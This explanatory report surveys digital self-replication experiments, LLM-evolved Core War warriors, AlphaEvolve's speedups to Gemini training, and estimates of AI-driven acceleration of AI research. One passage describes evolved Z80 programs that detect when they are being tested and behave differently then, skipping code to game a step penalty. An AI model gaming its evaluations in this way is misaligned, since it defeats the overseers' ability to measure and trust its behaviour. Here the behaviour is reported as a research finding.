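When C G and colleagues put all 914 copiers into one population, the outcome was more predictable. In 131 of 200 runs, the winning program descended from one of three of the fastest copiers. If copiers arise so rarely that the first one has no competition, its particular abilities matter greatly. If many arise at once, the fastest usually win, whether or not they have the most potential for later evolution. In this experiment, the winners happened to belong to the more evolvable type.

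### The 2024 soup experiment

The Avida searches tested each program separately, but in *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) let random programs run on one another. Their soup held 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). In their main language, BFF, a few of these numbers are instructions and the rest do nothing. The instructions move two pointers along the memory, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, increase or decrease a byte by one, and repeat a stretch of code.

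The system picks two programs at random and joins them into a string of 128 bytes. It runs this string as one program, up to a fixed number of steps, then cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup. Code and data share the same memory, so a program can rewrite itself or its partner. If the first program contains a loop that copies its 64 bytes over the second, two copies of the first program return to the soup. The system does not score programs and has no built-in command for reproduction.

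Copiers took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs, where an epoch is one round of pairings across the soup. They took over within the first 128 epochs in only three runs in 1,000, but in 22% of runs when the researchers placed one working copier in the soup at the start. So even a working copier often fails to spread, at least at first. When one does spread, the number of steps it needs to fill half the soup is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the population. A copier that doubled every epoch would fill half the soup in 16 epochs.

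Agüera y Arcas described one of his first runs, on a laptop, in Nautilus magazine. Imperfect copiers appeared almost immediately. After about 6 million interactions, programs abruptly began copying themselves in full. Further changes followed, and the number of operations per interaction rose from a few to thousands.

The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the soup. A compression program stores repeated passages only once, so a soup full of copies becomes much smaller. But a soup of nothing but zeros also compresses well, so they used a measure called high-order entropy. This is the number of bits per byte needed to encode the soup based only on how often each byte value occurs, minus the number of bits per byte after compression. Both numbers are about 8 in a random soup and about 0 in a soup of zeros, so the difference is about 0 in either case. If the soup consists of copies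 of one program with 64 different bytes, the first number is 6 and the second is almost 0, so the difference is close to 6.

Copiers also arose in Forth, an established programming language, and in the machine code of the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. None arose in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. The shortest SUBLEQ copier that the researchers could write took 60 bytes, while the copying loop itself in one version of BFF takes four. A particular four-byte sequence turns up at a given position about once in 4 billion tries, and a particular 60-byte sequence about once in 10^144. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, since many different sequences may work, but they show why copiers are more likely to arise by chance in languages where the copying routine can be short.

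Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that the copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another, rather than by chance. Early takeovers were rare, which seemed to support this argument by suggesting that a random starting soup almost never contained a copier that could spread.

### Finding copiers without a soup

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, re-examined this argument and reached a different conclusion. Two of the five researchers, Luca Versari and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, had also worked on the original experiment. In that experiment, compression showed only when copiers took over, but for the new study the researchers had a detector that could test a single program.

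The detector puts the program in front of 64 bytes of random noise and runs the pair. It then moves whatever is in the second half to the front, adds fresh noise and runs the pair again, for five generations in all. It repeats the procedure with different noise and compares the resulting programs with the original and with one another. The program's score, from 0 to 64, is the number of bytes that reliably survive, and a program that scores at least 48 counts as a self-replicator. The threshold is below 64 because some copiers leave a few unimportant bytes uncopied. Any threshold above about 20 gives similar results.

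Knierim and colleagues then counted how many programs they had to test before finding the first copier. Each interaction in the soup can change two programs, so it counts as two tests.

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Interactions in the soup | 5 million |
| Random sampling, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random sampling, with the byte frequencies that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
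| Random sampling, half instructions and half other bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

A copier appeared in the soup about six times as fast as with uniform sampling, but the best tuned sampling was about 53 times as fast as the soup. Uniform sampling is slow because most of its bytes do nothing. Including the number 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program length apart, so the copy lands in the right place.

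Adami and LaBar had used the same idea to search for self-copying programs in Avida. They illustrated it by searching for the seven-letter word "origins". They did not find it in a billion strings of random letters, but found it twice in a billion strings generated with the letter frequencies of English.

Tuned sampling used the researchers' knowledge of the language, which might make the comparison seem unfair. The choice of 64 in particular drew on an understanding of how copying works. But the half-and-half mixture needs only a list of the instructions, and it was still 11 times as fast as the soup. Sampling with the soup's own byte frequencies was about three times as fast as the soup. So even if the soup's main contribution was to discover useful frequencies, the half-and-half mixture did better with a simple guess.

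Another objection is that sampling replaces a whole program each time, whereas an interaction in the soup changes only 1% to 2% of the bytes before a takeover. Knierim and colleagues therefore also tried changing each byte with a small probability and testing the result. With a 1% chance per byte, the search needed 440 million programs when all new byte values were equally likely. It needed 4.1 million with the half-and-half mixture and 990,000 with the number 64 added. Interaction is far better than mutation with equally likely byte values, but not as good as mutation with a sensible choice of bytes.

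These results also explain why early takeovers were rare in the 2024 experiment. Only one random program in tens of millions is a copier, so a starting soup of 131,072 programs will hardly ever contain one. Running the soup for millions of interactions produces millions of new programs that might be copiers, as does any other process that keeps changing the programs.

### Why takeover needs interaction

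A search that samples programs independently can find one that copies itself, but that program can never take over because the sampled programs cannot overwrite one another. A takeover requires shared memory or some other way for copies to replace what was there before.

Knierim and colleagues also separated the two stages within the soup. They suspected that copiers might have to be built from smaller pieces that had already been copied and combined there. They defined a merger as the copying of neighbouring bytes that no program had copied together before. Mergers form a family tree, and its depth shows how many rounds of combination went into a piece of code. In some runs they limited this depth and cancelled every interaction that exceeded the limit. In others they limited the number of distinct pieces in the tree.

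Copiers still appeared under these limits, and even a limit of two delayed them only modestly, but they no longer took over. In the most extreme version, the researchers cancelled all copying, so programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one. Even then, 40% of runs produced a program that passed the detector's test within 50 million epochs.

Knierim and colleagues concluded that interaction between BFF programs is not an unusually powerful way to search for copiers. They still think living things benefit greatly from recombining genes, but no longer consider these interactions a good model of recombination. Runaway growth in numbers requires a copier to appear and then spread, and the experiments separate the chances of these two events. Changing the mix of bytes can make a copier much more likely to appear without affecting whether its copies have room to spread.

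### Copiers that must also solve problems

In the 2024 soup, a program needed only to copy itself. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added tasks to see whether copiers would evolve other abilities. They started with 524,288 (2^19) random 32-byte programs in Z80 machine code. They divided the programs into 32 groups, each with its own grid and a polynomial to compute, such as 2n, n² + n or n³. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so the harder polynomials require loops of repeated addition.

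Before each possible interaction, the system tests a program on three numbers between 0 and 15. A program that fails has a 30% chance of interacting, while passing can raise that chance to as much as 100%. If the interaction goes ahead, the system joins the program to a partner, runs the pair and splits them, as in the earlier soup. The partner is a neighbour in 95% of cases and can otherwise come from any group. Passing the test gives a program more chances to reproduce, but it must still carry the code that does the copying. In Avida, by contrast, solving a task makes the program itself run faster.

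The first copiers to take over used almost all of their 32 bytes for a long chain of instructions that loaded two bytes at a time and pushed them into the partner's memory. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could compute something. The copiers had no room to compute anything themselves, so the number of solved tasks fell.

More compact copiers later replaced them, using LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. Such a copier needs only four bytes, which leaves 28 for other code. Once the compact copiers spread, the number of solved tasks recovered and rose past its earlier level.

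The compact copiers replaced the long chains partly because they tolerate mutations better, since most random changes fall outside the copying code. This also happened without tasks, but more slowly, even though every program could then interact at the full rate. Tasks made the free space more valuable. When Cicala and colleagues disabled LDIR and two similar instructions, programs built a copying loop around an instruction that moves one byte at a time. This loop consistently replaced the long chains when there were tasks, but without them the replacement was still incomplete after 10 million epochs.

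### The effect of a running cost

Cicala and colleagues also charged programs for the time they spent on the test. If a program passes after executing k instructions on average, its chance of interacting is

p = 1 − Ck/512

where 512 is the most instructions a program may execute and C sets the cost. With C = 0.3, the usual setting, a program that uses 55 instructions has a 97% chance and one that uses all 512 has a 70% chance. At C = 0.7, the highest cost they tried, a correct program that uses all 512 has the same 30% chance as a program that fails.

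Higher penalties did not change how often programs solved the tasks, but programs stopped sooner, most by executing a halt instruction once they had the answer. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to behave differently during the test and during reproduction. They used a memory register that always holds zero during reproduction and, during the test, holds the input number, which is nonzero 15 times out of 16. Some halted only when the register held a nonzero number.

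One program that computed n² skipped its copying code during the test in a more intricate way. During the calculation, the two bytes that encode LDIR were part of a memory address. When the register held zero, the program jumped to a different starting point, from which the processor read the same two bytes as the copying instruction. The researchers penalized only the steps taken during the test, so the program saved steps there and could still copy itself.

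### Why isolated populations failed on hard tasks

A large population did not help programs solve the harder polynomials when they all worked on the same one. When Cicala and colleagues devoted all 524,288 programs to one task at a time, the programs solved at most 15 of the easiest tasks. Giving partial credit for answers close to the correct one made no significant difference.

Linked groups did much better, although each had only 16,384 programs. They solved the 18 linear tasks in most runs, the ten quadratic tasks in roughly 50% to 60% of runs, and the four cubic tasks in 3.8% to 7.0%. A task counted as solved when at least a tenth of the group gave the right answer for all 16 possible inputs. With no exchange between groups, no solutions evolved beyond those for the linear tasks. Too much exchange also hurt results, which were worse when half of all partners came from the whole population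 than when 5% did.

The exchange let code from an easier task become the starting point for a harder one. Cicala and colleagues tracked which solved groups had most recently contributed code to each lineage, and used the pattern to design a sequence of tasks that began with 2n, n² + n and 2n² + n. When they gave the whole population these tasks one at a time, it did much better on quadratic and cubic tasks than with a sequence that began with n, n² and n³. The tasks that looked easiest to a person were therefore not necessarily the most useful intermediate steps. As in the Avida experiments on complex features, success on the harder tasks depended on rewards for other tasks.

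Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which the system copied programs automatically. It solved quadratic tasks in more than 96% of runs on average and cubic tasks in 21.0% to 30.8%. Programs no longer had to use bytes for copying or risk damaging their own code. When copying had to evolve, lineages reached the same solutions by more varied routes, but this variety did not make up for the space and accuracy lost to self-copying.

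The 32-byte length limit restricted what any program could compute. The choice of tasks was also a limit, since some programs in a larger experiment with 64 groups evolved to compute sixth-degree polynomials.

### Copying on a shared energy budget

In the experiments so far, programs competed for space, and running long tests at most left them fewer chances to interact. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) made every instruction use energy from a limited supply. They started with 16,384 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes. Each program received 24 units of energy per round, used one unit per instruction and could store up to 255. The two programs in a pair ran at the same time, and the one with more energy was more likely to execute the next instruction. It could therefore overwrite the other program before that program finished copying.

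The researchers added an instruction, STEAL, that takes energy from the partner but wastes a fifth of it. Suppose copying uses 11 units, the length in bytes of a copier they could write by hand. Without stealing, each program gains 24 − 11 = 13 units in a round. If only one program steals 16 units, it keeps 12.8 of them and gains 25.8 in total, while its partner loses 3. If both steal, each gains 9.8. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because stealing brings a program 12.8 more units whatever its partner does, but both gain less if both steal than if neither does.

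Self-replicators still emerged and stealing remained rare even when the system paired programs at random and the programs had no memory of earlier encounters. Jha and colleagues call this cooperation, but the term fits only in a narrow sense because the non-stealing programs still reproduce by overwriting their partners.

Their explanation is that heavy stealing drains the energy a pair needs for copying. In a test without mutation, they added STEAL to 1% of a soup that also contained 1% working copiers. Stealers remained a minority, and their success fell sharply when the amount per theft rose from 16 to 32 units. In a wider set of runs, with a version of STEAL that was easier to evolve, stealers' average share of the population fell from 31% at 16 units per theft to 7.5% at 24, then rose to 23% at 32 and 30% at 64. Running out of energy may stop some stealers, but it does not explain all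 of these results.

The share of stealers hardly changed when the researchers varied how much stolen energy was lost, so this waste alone does not explain why stealing was rare. In a simpler mathematical simulation, stealers took over when reproduction depended on a program's energy after an encounter, while non-stealers took over when it depended on energy before the encounter. Jha and colleagues therefore attribute the rarity of stealing to the combination of wasteful theft and copying mechanisms that can themselves evolve.

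The distribution of energy also mattered. When some locations received much more energy than others, populations whose programs were paired at random ended up with simple copiers that had little energy. On a grid where programs interacted only with their neighbours, efficient copiers arose in the rich areas and later spread into the poorer ones.

In another experiment, programs received free energy only when their reserves were low, and could get more energy by solving addition problems. They solved fewer problems when free energy was easier to get. In all these experiments, any program could read and write all of its partner's memory. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that many real systems restrict such access, and that other kinds of machine code could change how much energy copying takes and the point at which stealers run out of energy.

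## Core War programs evolved by a language model

In the soups of the last section, a program spread by overwriting its neighbours. In Core War, a programming game that D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney published in 1984, programs called warriors can overwrite their opponents to kill them, and can win without copying themselves. People have written warriors ever since, and some have tried to evolve them by random mutation. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model to write and edit warriors, and made each new champion compete with earlier ones.

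### How warriors fight

In Core War, players write programs called warriors in Redcode, a simplified machine language. A battle takes place in a circular memory, usually of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The simulator puts each warrior at a random position, and the warriors take turns executing instructions. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, whereas Tierra let programs run one another's code but not overwrite it. A process dies when it tries to execute an instruction called DAT, so the basic attack is to write DATs where an opponent will soon run. A warrior can start extra processes, which share its turns, and it loses only when all of them are dead.

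Self-replication is one of three common strategies. A replicator fills the memory with copies of itself and runs them in parallel. Replicators are hard to wipe out but often fail to kill their opponents, so many of their battles end in ties. A bomber writes DATs at regular intervals without looking for a target, while a scanner locates the enemy before attacking. Players compare the three to rock, paper and scissors because replicators tend to beat bombers, bombers tend to beat scanners, and scanners tend to beat replicators.

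A replicator's copies last only until the battle ends, so evolving warriors requires an outside program to choose which source code to keep and alter for later battles. A warrior that never copies itself during a battle can therefore have thousands of descendants.

### Evolution by random mutation

*Evolutionary Programming to Optimize an Assembly Program* describes an early attempt to evolve warriors by randomly changing, inserting and deleting instructions and recombining parts of different warriors. In preliminary results, one evolved warrior won 38% of its battles against a common type of human-written warrior and tied 29%.

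Random mutation worked best in miniature versions of the game. An evolver called µGP produced some of the top "nano" warriors, which have at most five instructions. According to Kumar and colleagues, most such methods did not scale to the full-size game, where most random changes produce a program that doesn't work. Among the exceptions was an evolver called CCAI, which corewar.info's *Corewar Evolver* credits with the first evolved warriors to enter the '94nop hill, a standing competition in which new warriors challenge those already ranked.

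A language model can change several instructions together coherently, so it should waste fewer attempts than random mutation. Kumar and colleagues note that their system could also run on random mutation, but they report no comparison between the two and did not test their warriors against those from older evolvers. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how much the language model added.

### How Digital Red Queen works

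The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must evolve continually just to keep up with competitors that are also evolving. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

Digital Red Queen starts with a single warrior. Each round, the system evolves a new warrior to fight all the earlier ones, which never change. In *Digital Red Queen*, Sakana AI, the Japanese company that ran the project with MIT, describes this as a minimal version of existing methods rather than a new algorithm.

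Each round has many small steps. In each one, the system picks a warrior at random from an archive and gives its code to the language model, GPT-4.1 mini, with a short Redcode manual and an instruction to modify the code in ways that could improve it. The system then runs the new warrior in 20 simulated battles, with all the opponents in the memory at once and new starting positions each time.

The archive is a grid that sorts warriors by the number of processes they start and the amount of memory they use. Each square holds one warrior, which is replaced if a new warrior of the same type scores higher. At the end of a round, the highest-scoring warrior in the archive becomes the new champion. A mediocre warrior that behaves unusually can survive in the archive and become the starting point for a good one. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single square, so that only the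 best warrior survived, scores fell, especially in later rounds.

The score rewards both surviving and killing. A battle between N warriors is worth N points, spread evenly over up to 80,000 time steps. At each step, the warriors still alive share its points equally. If two warriors both survive to the end, each gets 1 point. If one kills the other halfway through, the winner gets 1.5 and the loser 0.5. If the kill comes a tenth of the way through, they get 1.9 and 0.1. A warrior that scores best in a battle with several opponents can still lose a duel with one of them.

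### Specialists that beat one opponent

Kumar and colleagues first ran the system for one round against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 steps per opponent. This produced 294 specialists.

| Warriors tested | Measure | Share of the 294 human warriors |
|---|---|---|
| One unaided attempt by the model, on average | beaten | 1.7% |
| Best of eight unaided attempts | beaten by at least one | 22.1% |
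| All evolved specialists together | beaten by at least one | 89.1% |
| All evolved specialists together | beaten or tied by at least one | 96.3% |
| One evolved specialist, on average | beaten or tied | 27.9% |

Kumar and colleagues attribute the increase from 22.1% to 89.1% to evolution, but some of it must come from the number of attempts, because evolving the specialists took 294,000 steps in all. A fairer test would give the model as many unaided attempts.

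The last two rows show that the specialists together could beat or tie almost every human warrior, but a typical one could beat or tie little more than a quarter of them. Each was selected for beating one opponent, and most of its improvement did not carry over to others.

### Generality over many rounds

The main experiment ran for many rounds, starting from each of 96 human-written warriors. Kumar and colleagues varied how many previous champions each new warrior had to face, from only the latest one up to ten. They measured each champion's generality, the share of 317 human-written warriors it beat or tied in a duel. The system did not use this measure to select warriors.

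Average generality rose over the rounds regardless of how many previous champions took part. The researchers' example, one of the best warriors, beat 80.1% of the human-written warriors and beat or tied 84.5%. Evolving warriors against a changing set of opponents written by a language model can thus produce ones that also do well against those written by humans.

The best warriors in the archives tended to start many processes and use little memory. Among warriors with few processes, those that spread over more memory did better. This pattern is rough because Kumar and colleagues averaged scores from battles against different opponents.

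The researchers also tried to predict generality from source code alone. They converted each warrior's code into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. A simple linear formula using these numbers accounted for 46% of the variation in generality. That might be enough to discard weak candidates before running computationally intensive battles, but not enough to replace the battles.

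### Similar behaviour from different code

Warriors from the 96 runs also came to behave more alike, although the runs had started from different opponents. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against the 317 human warriors, and the differences between runs in these scores shrank from round to round. The code, as measured by embeddings, remained as varied as before. Sakana AI compares this to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately. The convergence was weak and did not appear in every run, only in the statistics for many runs together.

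Two features of the experiment may explain part of the convergence. Warriors that beat nearly all the human ones have similar lists of scores, however they fight, so the lists may become more alike simply because the warriors get better. Each run also began with a different human warrior, but the same language model produced every later opponent, so warriors in different runs faced increasingly similar opponents.

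Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested how a language model changes programs when there is no competition. They had the model mutate a small program, then mutate the result, and so on 300 times, and they accepted every valid change. The programs, written in a simple language, steered an agent around a grid. They counted the different structures in each chain, ignoring details such as whether the agent turned left or right.

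Chains of random mutations went through about 143 structures on average, while the median chain from the language model went through only about ten. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. The number of structures depended heavily on the wording of the request. A request for "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 140, about as many as random mutation, whereas a request for "a small mutation" produced 1.7. The choice of model also affected the results, and models that reasoned before answering produced more variety.

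The language model alone can therefore make programs converge. This doesn't fully explain the Core War result, where behaviour converged but code did not. Gurkan and colleagues suggest that selection may sometimes hide structural convergence rather than prevent it. The two studies also measured code differently, and embeddings may register changes in names and comments that don't affect a program's structure. Running Digital Red Queen with random mutation, or with a different model in each run, would help separate the effects of competition from those of the model.

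Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, did something close to the second test. They ran the Digital Red Queen code on four linked computers that exchanged champions after each round. With a different language model on each computer, 42% to 48% of the champions arriving from other computers filled an empty square in the receiving archive. With the same model on all four, 9% to 35% did. With mixed models, the combined archive filled 80.6% of its squares, compared with 59.0% with the same model on all four and 63.0% for a single computer making about as many model calls in total. Each model evidently tends to miss some kinds of warrior that others produce. Donaghy and Rastogi did not test whether separate runs converge in behaviour.

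### Cycles

A later champion does not always beat an earlier one in a duel. Champion A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. Each of the three loses to one of the others, so the most recent loses to an older champion.

When new warriors faced only the latest champion, cycles were common, because a warrior could win by exploiting one opponent's weakness even if that left it open to a strategy from a few rounds earlier. When they faced as many as ten previous champions, the total number of cycles fell by 77%. Some cycles remained, so a series of wins did not prove steady improvement, and Kumar and colleagues needed the fixed set of human-written warriors to show that the evolved warriors had become more general.

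### Why progress slowed

Kumar and colleagues fitted logarithmic curves to the trends over rounds. On such a curve, the gain from round 1 to round 2 equals the gain from round 2 to round 4 and from round 4 to round 8, so each equal gain takes twice as many rounds as the one before. The gain from round 10 to round 11 is only about a seventh of the gain from round 1 to round 2. A logarithm never levels off completely, but its gains keep shrinking, so this is not runaway improvement as the first section defined it. Generality also cannot exceed 100%. According to the fitted curves, behaviour would take an exponential number of rounds to converge fully.

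Part of the slowdown comes from the procedure itself. The second opponent makes up half of the opposition when it is added, but the tenth makes up only a tenth. As the list of champions grows, each addition changes the task less, so a warrior that did well in one round needs less change to do well in the next. A long history reduces cycling, but it also weakens the pressure to find something new. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) addresses a related problem in other games, where a pool of opponents becomes stale, by evolving the evaluator along with the strategies.

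Other limits stayed fixed. A warrior could have at most 100 instructions, the memory never grew, and nothing the warriors did could improve GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote every change. The warriors could not act outside the simulated computer, although the researchers had to modify the simulator because some generated programs produced astronomically large numbers.

Clark (2026) presented the experiment in *Import AI 440*, a newsletter on AI research, under the heading "To understand the future of the world". A single line of warriors adapted to its own past champions, which could not adapt in response. Sakana AI calls this an evolutionary arms race, but acknowledges that it differs from one between species, where both sides keep adapting, and suggests that later versions let many populations evolve at once. In *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, the company also describes the project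 as open-ended coevolution, which the slowing progress and converging behaviour do not support.

### Results with other language models

Kumar and colleagues saw no significant improvement from larger models in preliminary trials, but they gave no figures, so this is weak evidence. Later work also found that larger models are not reliably better. When Donaghy and Rastogi ran the original code on a single computer with newer models, peak generality was 77.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 75% with GPT-5.4-mini, and 65% with both GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They appear to have done very few runs per model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

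In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), each language model worked as an agent that could read battle logs, run its own tests and edit its code between rounds. In one test, the agent faced a ladder of 264 human-written Core War programs, ordered from weakest to strongest, and had to beat each one to advance. In another, the models' programs fought one another, and the results gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess.

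| Model | Highest human program beaten, out of 264 (best of five runs) | Core War rating against other models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 260 | 926 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 233 | 1043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 205 | 1641 |
| GPT-5 | 201 | 1199 |

GPT-5 mini climbed almost to the top of the ladder but had the lowest Core War rating of the eight models that competed with one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rating but stopped 55 places below GPT-5 mini on the ladder. Yang and colleagues describe the rankings from the two tests as broadly consistent across their games, but for these four models in Core War they are nearly reversed, so which model seems best at writing warriors depends on the opponents.

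Access to an opponent's code did not reliably help either. Yang and colleagues ran extra Core War tournaments among three of the models, in which each could read its opponent's code from the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read this code in 99.3% of rounds, and its share of wins fell by 1.8 percentage points. GPT-5 read it in only 12.8% of rounds, and its share rose by 7.8 points.

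## AlphaEvolve: evolved code that speeds up its own model's training

In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, Google's Gemini language models propose changes to programs, and Google used one of the resulting programs to train Gemini faster. By contrast, even a successful Core War warrior could not improve GPT-4.1 mini, the model that wrote it. AlphaEvolve's loop resembles Good's chain of machines that design better machines, and Google has published enough figures to estimate roughly how much one cycle speeds up training.

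### Language models as mutation operators

Ray designed a special language for Tierra because random changes break most ordinary programs. In the Python line "total = total + price", replacing one letter at random nearly always makes the line refer to something undefined or store the result in the wrong place. Many improvements also need several changes at once. If a random edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, three edits that only work together have a 1 in a billion chance of all being right. A language model has learned from a large amount of human code, so its edits usually run, and it can make all three in one step.

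In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues compared random mutation with a language model trained on changes that programmers had saved on the code-sharing site GitHub. They added bugs to a small working program and tested how well each method repaired it. Random mutation's chance of repairing the program in one step fell exponentially with the number of bugs and reached zero at five, while the model's success rate held up until the fifth bug. The researchers then used the model to evolve programs that built walking robots in a simulation.

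Google DeepMind applied the idea to mathematics in 2023 with FunSearch, which evolved a single function inside a program that people had written. One problem was to find the largest set of points in an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions in each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the newer system as extending this work from single functions to entire codebases.

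### How AlphaEvolve works

A person first describes the problem, supplies a starting program, usually a simple and slow one, and writes an evaluator. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle described in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). The system picks earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt. Gemini proposes modified versions, which the system compiles and passes to the evaluator. The system adds correct programs with high scores to the database, so they can appear in later prompts.

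AlphaEvolve uses two versions of Gemini. Flash is faster and generates many ideas, while Pro is more powerful and makes fewer but better suggestions. To keep the programs from becoming too similar, the database can divide them into "islands" that evolve separately, or sort them into a grid by features such as length, as Digital Red Queen sorted its warriors.

AlphaEvolve copies the programs' text, the language model varies it, and the evaluator selects among the results, so the programs never copy themselves. Gains can build up over many steps. For example, one program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices went through 15 mutations, which changed its optimizer, its starting values and the error it minimized.

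The amount of human work AlphaEvolve needs varies greatly. Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use the system, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Mathematicians can usually state exactly what would count as a new record, while in other sciences the requirements often become clear only after the first results.

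### What AlphaEvolve found

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969.

Google also used several of the evolved programs in its own computing. One is a scheduling rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to Google's machines. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a coming version of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip. It made FlashAttention, a routine that many language models use, up to 32.5% faster. It found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into smaller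 ones, which made the multiplications 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The 23% speedup cut total training time by only 1% because the routine accounts for a small part of training. Making something 23% faster cuts its running time by 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19%. For this to save 1% of the total, the routine must have taken about 5% of training time. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process cannot save more time than that part takes, so even a version of the routine that took no time would have saved only about 5%.

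### The gain from one turn of the loop

If training takes 1% less time, the same machines can do about 1% more of it. The opening section added up a series of gains that started at 10 points, with each gain *a* times the one before. If the series starts at 1 point instead, the total never exceeds 2% when *a* is 0.5, or 10% when *a* is 0.9. If every generation of Gemini cut training time by another 1%, training would be twice as fast after 69 generations. Even when *a* is 1.1, which counts as runaway improvement, the gains would take 26 generations to add up to 100%.

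If Google spread the capacity recovered by the scheduling rule evenly over all its work, training would get another 0.7%, for a total of about 1.7%. This gain is one-time, so keeping the rule in place for another year doesn't add a second 0.7%.

Nobody has published a measurement of *a* for this loop, but the size of the feedback suggests that *a* is small. A 1% saving shortens a 100-day training run by one day. For the loop to sustain itself, using that day for extra training would have to make Gemini good enough to find another saving of the same size. Gemini also improves for other reasons, such as more chips and researchers' own ideas, and Google DeepMind expects AlphaEvolve to improve with it. Later savings might therefore be larger than 1% even if the evolved code contributed almost nothing to the improvement.

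For the loop to accelerate, AlphaEvolve would also need new targets to improve, because hardware limits how fast any one routine can get. Each new target needs an evaluator, which people have so far supplied. AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize a routine from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. But the length of a cycle also depends on when Google trains the next Gemini, because a faster routine can't help that model until then.

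### Results and open versions in 2026

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used the system in designing its next TPUs. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes. Google DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it is unclear whether the second round of improvements sped up training more or less than the first.

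The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, a far larger gain than Gemini's 1%. The difference is little evidence of progress in AlphaEvolve itself, because the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and Google had presumably already optimized Gemini's training heavily.

Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and made it generally available in July 2026. Other developers had already built open versions, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Another, described in *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. With equal budgets and settings, it also beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems. CodeEvolve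 performed well for its cost with open-weight models, so this kind of search does not require a leading company's private model, although feeding the results back into the model does require control over how it is trained.

### From code written to capability gained

AlphaEvolve improves parts of the training process that a program can score. AI companies also use language models for much of the other work in building their next models, which creates a larger loop. This loop is harder to measure because research does not speed up in proportion to the amount of code written, and models do not improve in proportion to the speed of research.

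In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledged that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A model may use more lines than a person to do the same job, and code that is easy to produce encourages people to build things they once would have thought not worth the effort. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that the account appeared a week after the company filed to sell shares to the public, and that some observers suspected hype.

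The evidence on research speed comes largely from staff estimates. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. By October, staff estimated an average speed-up of about 12 times in informal polls on the company's Slack. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff voted with emoji and that METR considered the result very loose evidence.

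Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Claude has clearly become much better at this task, but Anthropic warns that real training would not necessarily speed up by the same amount, because the result depends on how inefficient the original code is.

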